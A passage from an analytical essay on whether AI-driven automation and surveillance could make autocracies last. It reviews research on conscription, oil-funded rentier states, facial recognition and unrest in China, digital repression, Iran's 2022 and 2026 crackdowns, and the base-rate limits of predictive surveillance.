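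Conscription had no such effect on votes for women, whom these states hardly ever conscripted, so the result probably reflects a bargain over military service. Canada made the exchange explicit in 1917, when it needed conscripts for the First World War but conscription had little popular support. The government gave the vote to everyone serving in its forces, including nurses and soldiers under 21. Soldiers seem to have gained the vote, but not necessarily control of the government. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and transitions to democracy more broadly, and conscript armies were no less likely to stage coups.

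Technology created this bargaining position and later weakened it. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, armies had to live off the land they marched through, so an army of millions would have starved. Railways could supply armies of up to a tenth of the population. In the late twentieth century, precision weapons made such armies less useful. The study has stronger evidence for the effect of railways than for the effect of precision weapons.

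Men kept the vote when armies shrank, so a right can outlast the need that helped create it. But those states still needed them as workers and taxpayers. A state with AI that could replace them both as soldiers and as workers would no longer need their taxes either.

### Income that does not depend on citizens

Oil-funded governments are the nearest precedent. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its revenue from rents, meaning income from owning a resource, rather than from taxes on what people earn. Such a government can keep taxes low and spend freely on public services and favours, which wins over possible challengers and gives everyone else less reason to demand a say.

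Ross concludes from hundreds of studies that oil wealth makes authoritarian governments last longer. Between 1960 and 1979, countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic. After 1979, countries without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as countries with it. Ross attributes the change to nationalisation. In the 1970s, most oil-rich developing countries nationalised their oil industries, which gave their rulers access to money that foreign companies had previously taken. In his data, which end in 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960.

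Haber and Menaldo dispute this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argue that comparing oil states with other states is misleading because the oil states may share some lasting trait that favours autocracy. When they instead followed countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, they found no sign that resource wealth hindered democracy. Andersen and Ross reject this conclusion but credit the study with controlling for many other factors.

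Andersen and Ross replied that most of those two centuries came before the nationalisations. According to Ross, adding a single variable for the years after 1980 overturns the result. Later work by Wright and colleagues found that oil deterred democratic transitions between 1980 and 2007 but not between 1947 and 1979. They also found that a critical part of the sceptics' analysis left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become democratic. Ross is a party to this dispute, but he grants the sceptics that short-term rises in oil income have no consistent effect. The effect seems to depend on many years of high revenue, perhaps because rulers need time to set up ways of distributing the money.

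Oil's political effects also vary by place. Norway, Canada and Denmark produce oil and are stable democracies. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without it. Dunning's explanation is that where inequality is high, oil money makes wealthy people less afraid that a democracy would take their property.

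Oil has probably helped many autocracies survive since about 1980, though researchers still argue about the conditions under which it does so. This gives us roughly one generation of evidence, which is too little to test durability over several generations. Oil states have also still needed people to run the wells, the ministries and the army.

### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could put every government in the position of an oil state. Their mechanism works as follows:

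1. Companies find that AI does junior office work more cheaply than people do. They stop hiring juniors, then replace more senior staff as the systems improve.
2. Income goes to the owners of AI and of the things it runs on, such as land, energy and data centres.
3. Governments raise more of their revenue from these owners and less from wages.
4. Schools, public transport and safety nets no longer pay for themselves by making citizens more productive, so governments have less reason to fund them.
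5. People without earnings cannot bargain by withholding work or taxes. They depend on charity, or on whatever threat they can still pose.

Drago and Laine expect this curse to be worse than the one that afflicts oil states. Oil's owners have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, but AI's owners would not have that reason. AI could also replace the officials and soldiers whom an oil state still has to employ. One objection is that oil states sell to foreigners with jobs, whereas a fully automated economy might run out of customers. Drago and Laine answer that much of the economy could serve the owners' own goals, from controlling territory to colonising Mars.

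Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, while mining and other extraction supply about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They say the curse is taking hold when rich countries' revenue starts to look like that of these three resource producers.

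Drago and Laine's own figures show that this test is weak. Norway and Congo depend on resources almost equally, yet Norway ranks second in the world on the UN's Human Development Index, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to its institutions, since it was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. If so, voters who still have power when their country automates might keep it.

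Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions serving them. One is deliberate, as when people vote or choose what to buy. The other happens without anyone trying, because a state or company that cannot run without people has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. As AI takes over the work, they argue, the second influence fades. That weakens the first, because people with less income have less weight as consumers and taxpayers. Companies that profit from AI also spend part of their gains on shaping laws and public opinion in favour of more automation, and firms and governments that hold back from automating fall behind their competitors.

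This could happen without anyone planning it, and it might not leave a ruler in control. Drago and Laine expect powerful people to direct the automated economy, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI to get advice, draft laws and find out what the law is, until decisions have little to do with what either citizens or politicians want. The result could be a very durable order that no one controls.

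Both arguments use rentier states as a precedent, so the disagreements about oil apply to them too. They also depend on AI improving until it can do nearly all work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Governments that can function without their citizens' taxes have varied widely in how they treat those citizens. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

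From a study of Oman in the 1960s and 1970s, Eibl and Hertog (2023) concluded in *From Rents to Welfare* that rulers with oil money spend it on the public when they fear that an organised mass movement will take over the central government. They then tested this on countries around the world. In oil-rich states that faced such a movement, secondary school enrolment over the next 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than in oil-rich states that did not. Separatist movements had no such effect, and neither did threats in countries without oil, where governments could not easily pay for both soldiers and schools.

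Threatened governments provided welfare but also became more repressive. The welfare result seems to depend on left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution. Eibl and Hertog acknowledge that such movements do not arise at random, but they think their controls deal with most of the problem this creates.

If Eibl and Hertog are right, Omanis had some bargaining power even though the state did not need their taxes, because they might have overthrown it. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers buy people off partly because the security forces may defect if a ruler relies on repression alone. Automated police and soldiers would remove that risk and much of the reason for generosity.

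They also argue that welfare programmes tend to survive because cutting them gives opponents a cause to rally around. Drago and Laine think a government that bought off its people could always return to repression. Oil states can't show which view is right, because none of them has been safe from revolt. But protests matter less to a ruler who can easily disperse them, so Drago and Laine's view seems more likely to hold in a state with fully automated enforcement.

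### Could a rich enough state satisfy everyone?

Even a selfish ruler might support the whole population if doing so took only a small share of the country's output. Suppose a country produces $50,000 per person a year and a comfortable life costs $25,000. Supporting everyone would take half of its output. If automation raised output tenfold and prices stayed the same, it would take 5 per cent. A ruler who cared about his subjects or feared them even slightly might gladly pay that.

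Research on oil money gives rulers who fear unrest another reason to pay well. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict but a small share can trigger it, and that direct payments to people work best.

Kulveit and colleagues warn, however, that AI systems could compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities more expensive even as the economy grows. Drago and Laine add that a country paying everyone an income out of taxes on AI could fall behind rivals that invested the money instead. These objections don't rule out universal comfort, but they suggest that it would remain a choice, which a ruler could reconsider every year.

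People can therefore have enough to live on without having leverage, which is the ability to harm someone by withholding something he needs. Kulveit and colleagues call it "relative disempowerment" when people keep or increase their wealth but lose influence over the economy and the state. An Omani child whose schooling the Sultan paid for was far better off than most children in Equatorial Guinea, but the schooling itself gave the family nothing to withhold from the Sultan.

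People who live on public money can still have leverage through the vote, as pensioners in democracies do, but only if leaders who lose elections leave office. When leaders refuse, people have traditionally gone on strike, withheld taxes and hoped that soldiers would disobey orders, but none of these would work against a fully automated state.

### Who still has to work in late 2026?

No country can yet do without its people's labour. Workers' pay has made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for more than a century, according to figures Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent. These figures change slowly and would not reveal a shift that had only just begun, but they show that even a rich economy is still far from being able to do without its workers.

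AI has advanced fastest in work done on a computer. Drago and Laine noted in April 2025 that the best models had solved 4.4 per cent of a set of real programming problems in 2023 and 49 per cent by the beginning of 2025. As of late 2026, the leading models solve the great majority of problems in tests of that kind. High scores don't mean that companies have replaced their employees, and Drago and Laine listed regulation, cost, unions and sceptical managers among the things that could delay this.

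Automation of physical work is further behind. Even Ukraine's ground robots need people to load and repair them. If humanoid robots could do labourers' jobs, they would still cost more than labourers earn in most of the world, at a rough estimate of $18 an hour. A state that no longer needed its own workers might still need chips from abroad.

Uneven automation would shift bargaining power between workers before eliminating it. Office workers would lose theirs early, while electricians, miners and mechanics might gain some, because everything else would depend on them. Drago and Laine cite modelling by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse as machines take over more and more tasks. If the share of tasks that only people can do stops shrinking before it reaches zero, wages fall sharply but later recover. A ruler who had automated nine-tenths of the economy could therefore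 still face a damaging strike at his power stations. He could also afford to pay a few thousand power workers extremely well without giving anything to the rest of the population.

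## What has AI surveillance done to protest and regime survival so far?

Power workers can threaten a ruler with a strike only if they can organise one, and surveillance may prevent that. Governments have used AI to watch their populations for about a decade, which is long enough to look for results. There is fairly good evidence that AI surveillance reduces protest, slight evidence that it reduces police hiring, and almost none that it helps governments survive. One of these effects can occur without the others. A government might prevent a hundred small protests and still fall to a large one, or it might prevent them only by hiring more police.

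### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) identified 9,267 incidents of local unrest (protests, demands and threats) between 2014 and 2020 using GDELT, a database that extracts events from news articles around the world. They then searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security bodies had signed with facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

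Police bought more of this technology after unrest in their prefecture, the level of government below a province. A standard deviation measures how much something typically varies. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

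This makes it hard to find out whether the technology works. If police buy it mainly in places prone to unrest, a simple comparison could suggest that facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police can't control. They used a statistical procedure to pick out the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest, such as thunder on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. They then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where police had already bought a lot of facial recognition.

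It did. Leaving out the control variables, their estimate was:

unrest ≈ 0.92W − 0.008A − 0.23(W × A)

Where the police had bought an average amount of AI by the previous quarter, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more AI, the same change in weather raised unrest by only 0.69, and with two more, by 0.46. Cameras without the software did not reduce the effect of the weather, while cameras and software together cut it by at least half.

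The 0.008 in the middle of the equation shows that, in average weather, having more AI made almost no difference to unrest. The technology seems to have stopped flare-ups when conditions favored them, without making people calmer in general.

Beraja and colleagues tested whether prefectures with a lot of AI were calmer simply because they were better governed. They ran a placebo test, which repeats an analysis with something that should have no effect, using AI purchases by public bodies such as schools, hospitals and banks. If good government explained the calm, these purchases should have predicted it too. Their estimated effect was only about a fifth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither past unrest nor the career ambitions of local officials explained the calm.

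Although the weather is random, police chose whether to buy facial recognition, and those who did may also have taken other steps that these tests missed. In some versions of the analysis, the main estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. News reports also miss some protests, although Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors generally don't suppress reports of local unrest. Most of the incidents were small, and many were only demands or threats, so the study gives little idea of how well facial recognition would work against a movement like the one in Leipzig. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI, at least not yet.

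But they also found that companies that won police contracts after unrest produced about 49 per cent more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. The role of AI surveillance might therefore grow, because spending on repression was helping to fund the technology that makes it easier.

### Fewer patrol officers, more desk officers

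Beraja and colleagues also found that a year after a police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of its recruits were going into desk jobs rather than patrols. This fits Tokson's argument that an automated police force needs fewer people.

This is only a small step in that direction. The study counted new police recruits, who averaged 59 a year per prefecture, not the total size of the police. It also left out the soldiers and paramilitaries whom a government calls in when local police lose control. Desk officers can also refuse orders, lose files or warn suspects, but they never have to face a crowd of their neighbours. If Berkowitz is right about programmers and electricians, desk officers may also find their work easier to live with than the patrol officers did.

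People who remain involved in enforcement may not be much of a check, either. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in different countries, including China's policing platform in Xinjiang and Sfera, a Russian facial-recognition system. They found that human oversight often existed on paper but failed because users did not follow the rules. They studied how governments design and run such systems, and did not measure the effect on protests or police numbers.

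### Stopping opponents before they organise

Facial recognition can help police find organisers before a protest starts. This is a form of what political scientists call preventive repression, the watching, tracking and censoring that a government does to keep opponents from mobilising. But phones and social media help the opponents too. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021), by Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu, uses game theory to analyse what happens when technology helps both sides.

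In their model, the government decides how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression, and the opposition decides how much effort, p, to put into organising. S(r) is the chance that the government stops the opposition from mobilising at all. G(p) is the chance that an opposition which does mobilise brings the government down. So:

chance that the government falls = [1 − S(r)] × G(p)

Better technology makes it easier for the government to repress and for the opposition to organise. The government represses more, partly because it is easier and partly because it expects more opposition. This makes the opposition less likely to succeed, so it may try harder or give up. Either way, the government becomes more likely to stop the opposition early. This holds even if the new technology helps only the opposition, because the government steps up repression in anticipation.

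The effect on the government's survival can be positive or negative. Suppose that S(r) = r and G(p) = p, and that each side's effort reduces its payoff by half the square of that effort, divided by the level of technology, t. The government's best choice is then r = t²/(1 + t²), and the opposition's is p = t/(1 + t²).

| Technology (t) | Repression (r) | Organising (p) | Chance that the government falls |
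|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8% |

In this invented example, better technology at first puts the government in more danger and later makes it much safer. Egypt may have followed a similar course. Dragu and Lupu note in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* that Hosni Mubarak's government was not very good at digital surveillance when protesters used social media to help bring it down in 2011. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government has invested heavily in surveillance and censorship, and Egypt has not seen a comparable movement since. Dragu and Lupu say preventive repression may be part of the reason.

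In the model, the government's agents never ignore an order, so it leaves out the problem that decided events in Leipzig. Dragu and Lupu recognise that rulers must pay their agents and may be let down by them, but they treat both as part of the cost of repression.

Surveillance can also change how a ruler treats people who do not protest. Xu Xu (2021) argued in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that a dictator who cannot tell who his enemies are has a reason to keep everybody fairly content, for example by paying for public services. A dictator who can identify his few enemies can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties before and after they received new digital surveillance systems. After the systems arrived, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods.

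This supports Drago and Laine's fear that a ruler who is safe from revolt will stop buying people off. Security spending also rose in Xu's counties, which complicates the evidence on police hiring. The two findings are compatible if the extra money went to equipment, or if the earlier systems Xu studied created more work for police than facial recognition did later.

### Do governments that use these tools last longer?

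Comparing Chinese prefectures cannot show whether facial recognition helps a regime survive, because the same party has ruled all of them throughout. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compares dictatorships around the world between 2001 and 2017 to study digital repression, the use of the internet, social media and AI to monitor, censor or punish opponents.

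They measured it with experts' ratings of six practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and setting up state-controlled social media. None is specific to AI. A government can score highly by repeatedly switching off the internet, which takes very little technical skill.

In an average year, 58 per cent of the dictatorships faced at least one protest of 50 or more people. When a dictatorship increased its digital repression by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of a protest fell by four to six percentage points. After a fraudulent election in 2013, for example, Cambodia's government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province and set up a "Cyber War Team" to watch for criticism online. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also put down the protests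 by force, so the decline can't be attributed to the digital measures alone.

Frantz and colleagues found that torture and political killings increased along with digital repression, which suggests that digital tools help governments target violence rather than replace it. In Egypt, the government put software on dissidents' phones to read their files and email, track their locations and see whom they had contacted. Police then arrested at least 33 people. Even with such software, states still needed people willing to arrest the targets and, in some countries, to torture them.

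The results on survival are much weaker. Dictatorships in the sample had about a 3.8 per cent chance of collapsing in any given year, compared with about 2.5 per cent for those with one unit more digital repression. The difference was not statistically significant when Frantz and colleagues used other standard methods. When they followed each regime over time, increasing digital repression had almost no effect on its risk of collapse.

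Even under the more favourable estimate, most dictatorships would not last for generations. If the yearly risk stayed at 3.8 per cent, a dictatorship would have about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 75 years. At 2.5 per cent, the chance would roughly triple, to about 15 per cent.

Only 41 regimes in the study collapsed, which makes small effects hard to detect, and the data end just as many governments were starting to buy AI. The Chinese data on unrest end in 2020. Both studies cover states in which people still did most of the repression, so they provide little evidence about full automation. Full automation could have effects that do not appear when a government automates a tenth or even half of the work, because the remaining enforcers can still refuse orders.

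### Why mass campaigns fail more often

Popular movements have succeeded less often since about 2010. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, counted campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government or win a territory's independence. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from 65 per cent in the 1990s to less than 34 per cent after 2010, when only 8 per cent of violent campaigns succeeded.

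Chenoweth put more weight on changes in protest campaigns than on surveillance to explain why they now succeed less often, though governments have certainly learned from one another how to handle protests. Campaigns in the 1990s involved an average of 2.7 per cent of the population at their peak, compared with 1.3 per cent for those after 2010. The later campaigns also relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes, and more of them had a violent fringe. Frantz and colleagues argue that social media lets people gather a crowd without first building an organisation that could sustain a long campaign. The weakest dictatorships may also have already fallen, leaving movements to confront the stronger ones.

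The timing suggests that AI did not start the decline in protest movements' success rates. The decline began around 2010, before many police forces had facial recognition, and violent rebels also became less successful. AI could still have made it harder for movements to succeed later in the decade.

Chenoweth's figures may also understate how well surveillance works. They include only campaigns that got going, whereas Dragu and Lupu expect technology to help governments mainly by stopping movements before that point. A movement that the police broke up at its third meeting would be missing from the figures rather than counted as a failure.

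Frantz and colleagues found that protests account for a growing share of the dictatorships that fall. This appears to contradict this gloomy picture, but the share grew mainly because coups became much rarer. Protests brought down 16 per cent of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, and 23 per cent of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. But 198 fell in the first period and only about 40 in the second, so protests brought down roughly one dictatorship every two years in both periods.

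### Cameras and headscarves in Iran

Iran has used both surveillance and force against a population that kept resisting. In September 2022, Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her over her headscarf. The protests that followed lasted for months, and security forces killed at least 551 people, according to *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran in 2025* (2026), by Mai Sato, the United Nations special rapporteur on human rights in Iran.

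After the protests, the government turned to technology to enforce the dress code. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras to identify women without headscarves and text them warnings. A UN fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that the authorities were also using drones, facial recognition at the entrance of a university in Tehran, and an app called Nazer. Approved users could report the number plate of a car carrying an unveiled woman, and the owner would receive a text threatening to impound the car.

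Many women in Iran continued to go out unveiled despite the surveillance, and in December 2024 the government postponed a law that would have imposed harsher penalties. The police could already see that a woman was unveiled. Cameras helped them identify her, and software could send her a warning, but people still had to impound cars and prosecute women. When huge numbers of people break a rule, identifying one more does little to help the state enforce it.

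Iran had meanwhile built other tools for controlling dissent. Sato describes a domestic network that can keep running when the government cuts the country off from the global internet. The police can trace SIM cards to their owners, and intelligence agencies have reportedly collected people's social media follower lists in bulk. In June 2025, authorities in several cities pressured public employees, including health workers, into installing surveillance apps on their own phones.

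### January 2026

None of this prevented the largest challenge the government had faced in decades. Protests over economic hardship began on 28 December 2025 and soon spread to all 31 provinces. Sato writes that the participants came from across Iranian society and wanted a fundamental change in how the country was governed. Many of the people who contacted her had no history of activism, so a system that looks for known dissidents would have been unlikely to flag them in advance.

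On 8 January, the government shut down nearly all telecommunications, and its forces began killing protesters on a much larger scale. The government was no longer trying to identify opponents discreetly before they could act. The shutdown made it harder for protesters to coordinate, for injured people to get help and for anyone to find out what was happening. It lasted about three weeks, and small and medium-sized businesses that depended on the internet reported losing up to 80 or 90 per cent of their revenue. The shutdown must also have deprived the police of much of the online activity they normally monitor.

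Armed men did the killing. Sato describes witness accounts and videos of security forces using vehicle-mounted machine guns, rifles, shotguns and handguns, and firing at unarmed crowds from rooftops. In the northern city of Rasht, protesters fled into the bazaar, which caught fire, and security forces shot at them as the flames drove them out. Witnesses there saw uniformed officers on motorcycles and masked members of the Basij, a volunteer militia, in ordinary clothes.

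Estimates of the death toll differ widely, partly because the shutdown kept people from reporting deaths. The government described 690 of the dead as terrorists and said terrorists had killed the others. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) disputes the official total and gives a higher count, though the group considered even that count far too low. HRANA, a US-based news agency run by activists, verifies deaths through contacts in Iran. Its figures were accurate in earlier unrest, according to Gulf News' *Death toll from Iran's crackdown on protests rises beyond 7,000, activists say* (2026).

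Higher estimates rely on less direct evidence. The *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* (2026) includes one. Hashim Moazenzadeh, a surgeon in France who is in touch with Iranian hospitals, gave Euronews (2026) another. Prothom Alo's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000* reports that the highest figure, for 8 and 9 January alone, came from a Persian-language television channel based abroad.

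| Who made the count | Period covered | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | to 21 January | 3,117 |
| Iran Human Rights | to 22 January | at least 3,428 |
| HRANA | to 15 February | 7,015 confirmed, 11,744 under review |
| Estimate in the country bulletin | to mid-January | 12,000 to 20,000 |
| Moazenzadeh, from hospital sources | to late January | at least 22,000 |
| Television channel based abroad | 8 and 9 January | more than 36,500 |

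A death toll of at least 7,000 seems well supported, and the true number may be much higher. HRANA's confirmed total includes at least 6,508 protesters and 214 members of the security forces, a ratio of about thirty to one. The government had enough men who were willing to keep shooting, which the commanders in Leipzig could not count on.

### The hunt afterwards

Once the streets were quiet, the authorities pursued people who had taken part in the protests. Human Rights Activists in Iran's *US-based rights group says Iran death toll tops 7,000* puts the number of people detained at 52,941. The country bulletin reports that by 28 January, security agencies had summoned more than 11,000 people and state media had broadcast 261 forced confessions. Police reportedly arrested people inside hospitals.

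The hunt continued during the war the United States and Israel began against Iran in February. Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026), based on interviews with more than 75 people, describes the fiercest repression in decades. Police jailed a 21-year-old student for filming protests in his town, and investigators later accused him of involvement in an official's death. Security forces dragged a 15-year-old out of bed, and he next appeared blindfolded in a video confession. Intelligence officers repeatedly visited the family of Zahra, a 23-year-old in Istanbul, and threatened to arrest her mother over Zahra's Instagram posts.

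Digital tools probably made a search on this scale easier. A protester's phone or social media account can provide evidence long after a protest ends, and Zahra's posts exposed her even though she was abroad. It is unclear how often facial recognition led police to suspects, but people made the arrests, conducted the interrogations and delivered the threats. Since the shutdown, the government has also restored internet access selectively, and in some institutions only users who register or pass a security check can get online. Dragu and Lupu would expect this of a government whose preventive repression has just failed.

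The Iranian government used technology to cut communications, collect evidence and send warnings. The technology did not stop the uprising from forming, and it could not have put it down. Even if it had failed completely, the government might still have survived January by shooting protesters, but it is hard to see how cameras could have saved the government if its armed men had refused to shoot.

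Many Iranians told Reuters that fear was keeping them off the streets, but it has not kept everyone at home. Euronews' *Bus crash protest in Iran turns into anti-regime demonstration* (2026) reports that a protest over a bus crash in November 2026 turned into a demonstration against the government.

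## Can automated surveillance tell opponents from everyone else?

Most of the Iranians police hunted after January 2026 had made themselves visible by protesting, filming or posting. A ruler who wants to stop a movement before it forms has to find opponents who have not yet acted in public. Any system that searches for them will make mistakes, either flagging innocent people as threats (false positives) or missing real threats (false negatives).

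Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that rulers have to choose between missing opponents and picking up innocent people, which they call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma." A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and somebody must set the threshold at which the police act. With a low threshold, the police catch more opponents but also pick up more innocent people, who may turn against the government. With a high threshold, they pick up fewer innocent people but miss more opponents.

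Having officers check each alert before anyone acts on it would prevent some wrongful arrests. But alerts would pile up, and the government would lose much of the speed it bought the system for.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main doubts about AI concern searches through millions of people whom nobody has reason to suspect. They accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect. Even that can go wrong, as when a facial-recognition error put an innocent woman, Angela Lipps, in jail for more than five months, according to Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions*.

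### The arithmetic of rare threats

American security agencies have long faced this choice with the polygraph, or lie detector. Fienberg (2002), introducing *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, described an imaginary agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If the agency set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 people would fail, almost all of them innocent. If it set the test so that only about 40 people failed, it would miss eight of the spies. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) explains that the number of mistakes depends on the test's accuracy, the threshold and the base rate, or how common spies are.

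Political opponents who pose a serious threat may be much rarer than one in a thousand. Suppose that a million people include ten real threats, and that a test flags 99 per cent of threats and clears 99 per cent of innocent people. It will flag:

10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 threats

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 innocent people

If a test screens a million people, correctly flags ten threats and wrongly flags one in 100 innocent people, only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. They are right about the trade-off, but the numbers depend heavily on the test's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000, the police would have about ten innocent people and ten threats on their list, and could easily investigate all of them.

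Combining three mediocre tests, each 99 per cent accurate, seems an easier way to solve the problem. If the tests' errors are independent, about 100 innocent people will fail both of the first two. The third test leaves about one innocent person on the list, along with nearly all ten threats.

Real tests are rarely independent in this way, because they tend to be wrong about the same people for the same reasons. A woman whose brother is a dissident might ring him often, visit his flat and read what he writes. Her phone records, movements and reading would each make her look like a dissident too, so the second and third tests would probably repeat the mistake of the first.

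*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found shared mistakes of this kind. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

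Taking the majority answer of several models can be less accurate than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a wrong answer sometimes received more votes.

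Forecasting is closer to what the police would be doing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. (A correlation of 0 would mean the errors were unrelated, and 1 that they rose and fell together.) Some of the correlation between models probably reflects events nobody could have foreseen, but who will join a rebellion can also be impossible to foresee.

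None of these studies tested police systems. As an illustration, suppose that each new test repeats half of the mistakes that the previous ones left:

| Number of tests | Innocents still flagged, independent tests | Innocents still flagged, half of mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 2,500 |

A ruler would gain little by buying three surveillance systems that use the same data, because they would probably make the same mistakes. All three might flag a dissident's sister as an opponent and miss a plotter who left his phone at home. To clear the sister, the police need a different kind of evidence, such as a search of her flat or a long conversation with her. Until recently, they had to send someone to get it.

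False positives are mainly a problem for a ruler with few opponents. If a tenth of the million people oppose the government, the same test flags 99,000 opponents and only 9,000 innocent people. More than nine in ten of those flagged are opponents, but the police now have 108,000 people to deal with. Iran had this difficulty with unveiled women.

### People and officials who learn the system

Accuracy can also decline after a system is deployed. Anastasopoulos and Lian apply Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. When people learn which words, journeys or contacts attract attention, they avoid them. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how Chinese internet users invent puns, euphemisms and words that sound like banned ones.

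The police can adapt too. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that warns police as an incident starts to develop. If the system misses an incident, it reviews the recordings to improve its detection. Institutions across China have proposed similar systems that would combine street cameras, satellites, noise sensors, social media posts and reports from social services.

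Evasion hampers opponents too. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* argues that facial recognition and movement tracking have made it significantly harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. A group that gives up phones and meets only in person may stay hidden, but it will recruit slowly, so some of the groups that a system misses may be harmless for as long as they hide from it.

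Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials also distort what they report, hiding unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance. A model trained on these reports will repeat the distortions, and its output may look more objective than the reports themselves. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have reasons to overstate how well the systems work.

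China's Covid-19 figures may be an example. *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (Pei, 2023) notes that reported infections fell in the two weeks around the Communist Party's congress in October 2022 and rose rapidly afterwards. Local authorities may have tightened restrictions to avoid embarrassing the leadership, or the health authorities may not have reported all the cases.

AI might let the leadership get information without relying on its own officials, since a county chief has less chance to hide a protest when a camera sends pictures straight to Beijing. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) write that AI policing platforms are meant to give the centre a better view of a fragmented security bureaucracy. They call this a workaround rather than a restructuring, and warn that it may create new vulnerabilities.

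### Health codes and the Henan depositors

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's health codes. During the pandemic, an app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or even leave home. The codes were supposed to measure the risk of infection, not disloyalty, but the government applied thresholds to a whole population and used force based on the result. It quarantined some people without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

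In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province suspended withdrawals, freezing as much as $1.5 billion of thousands of customers' money. Some of them protested in May. Hong Kong Free Press' *China Covid pass system allegedly used to block protest* (2022) reports that in June, depositors said their Covid pass codes had turned red and kept them from protesting again, while the authorities suggested a database glitch might be responsible. Some dissidents had already made similar complaints.

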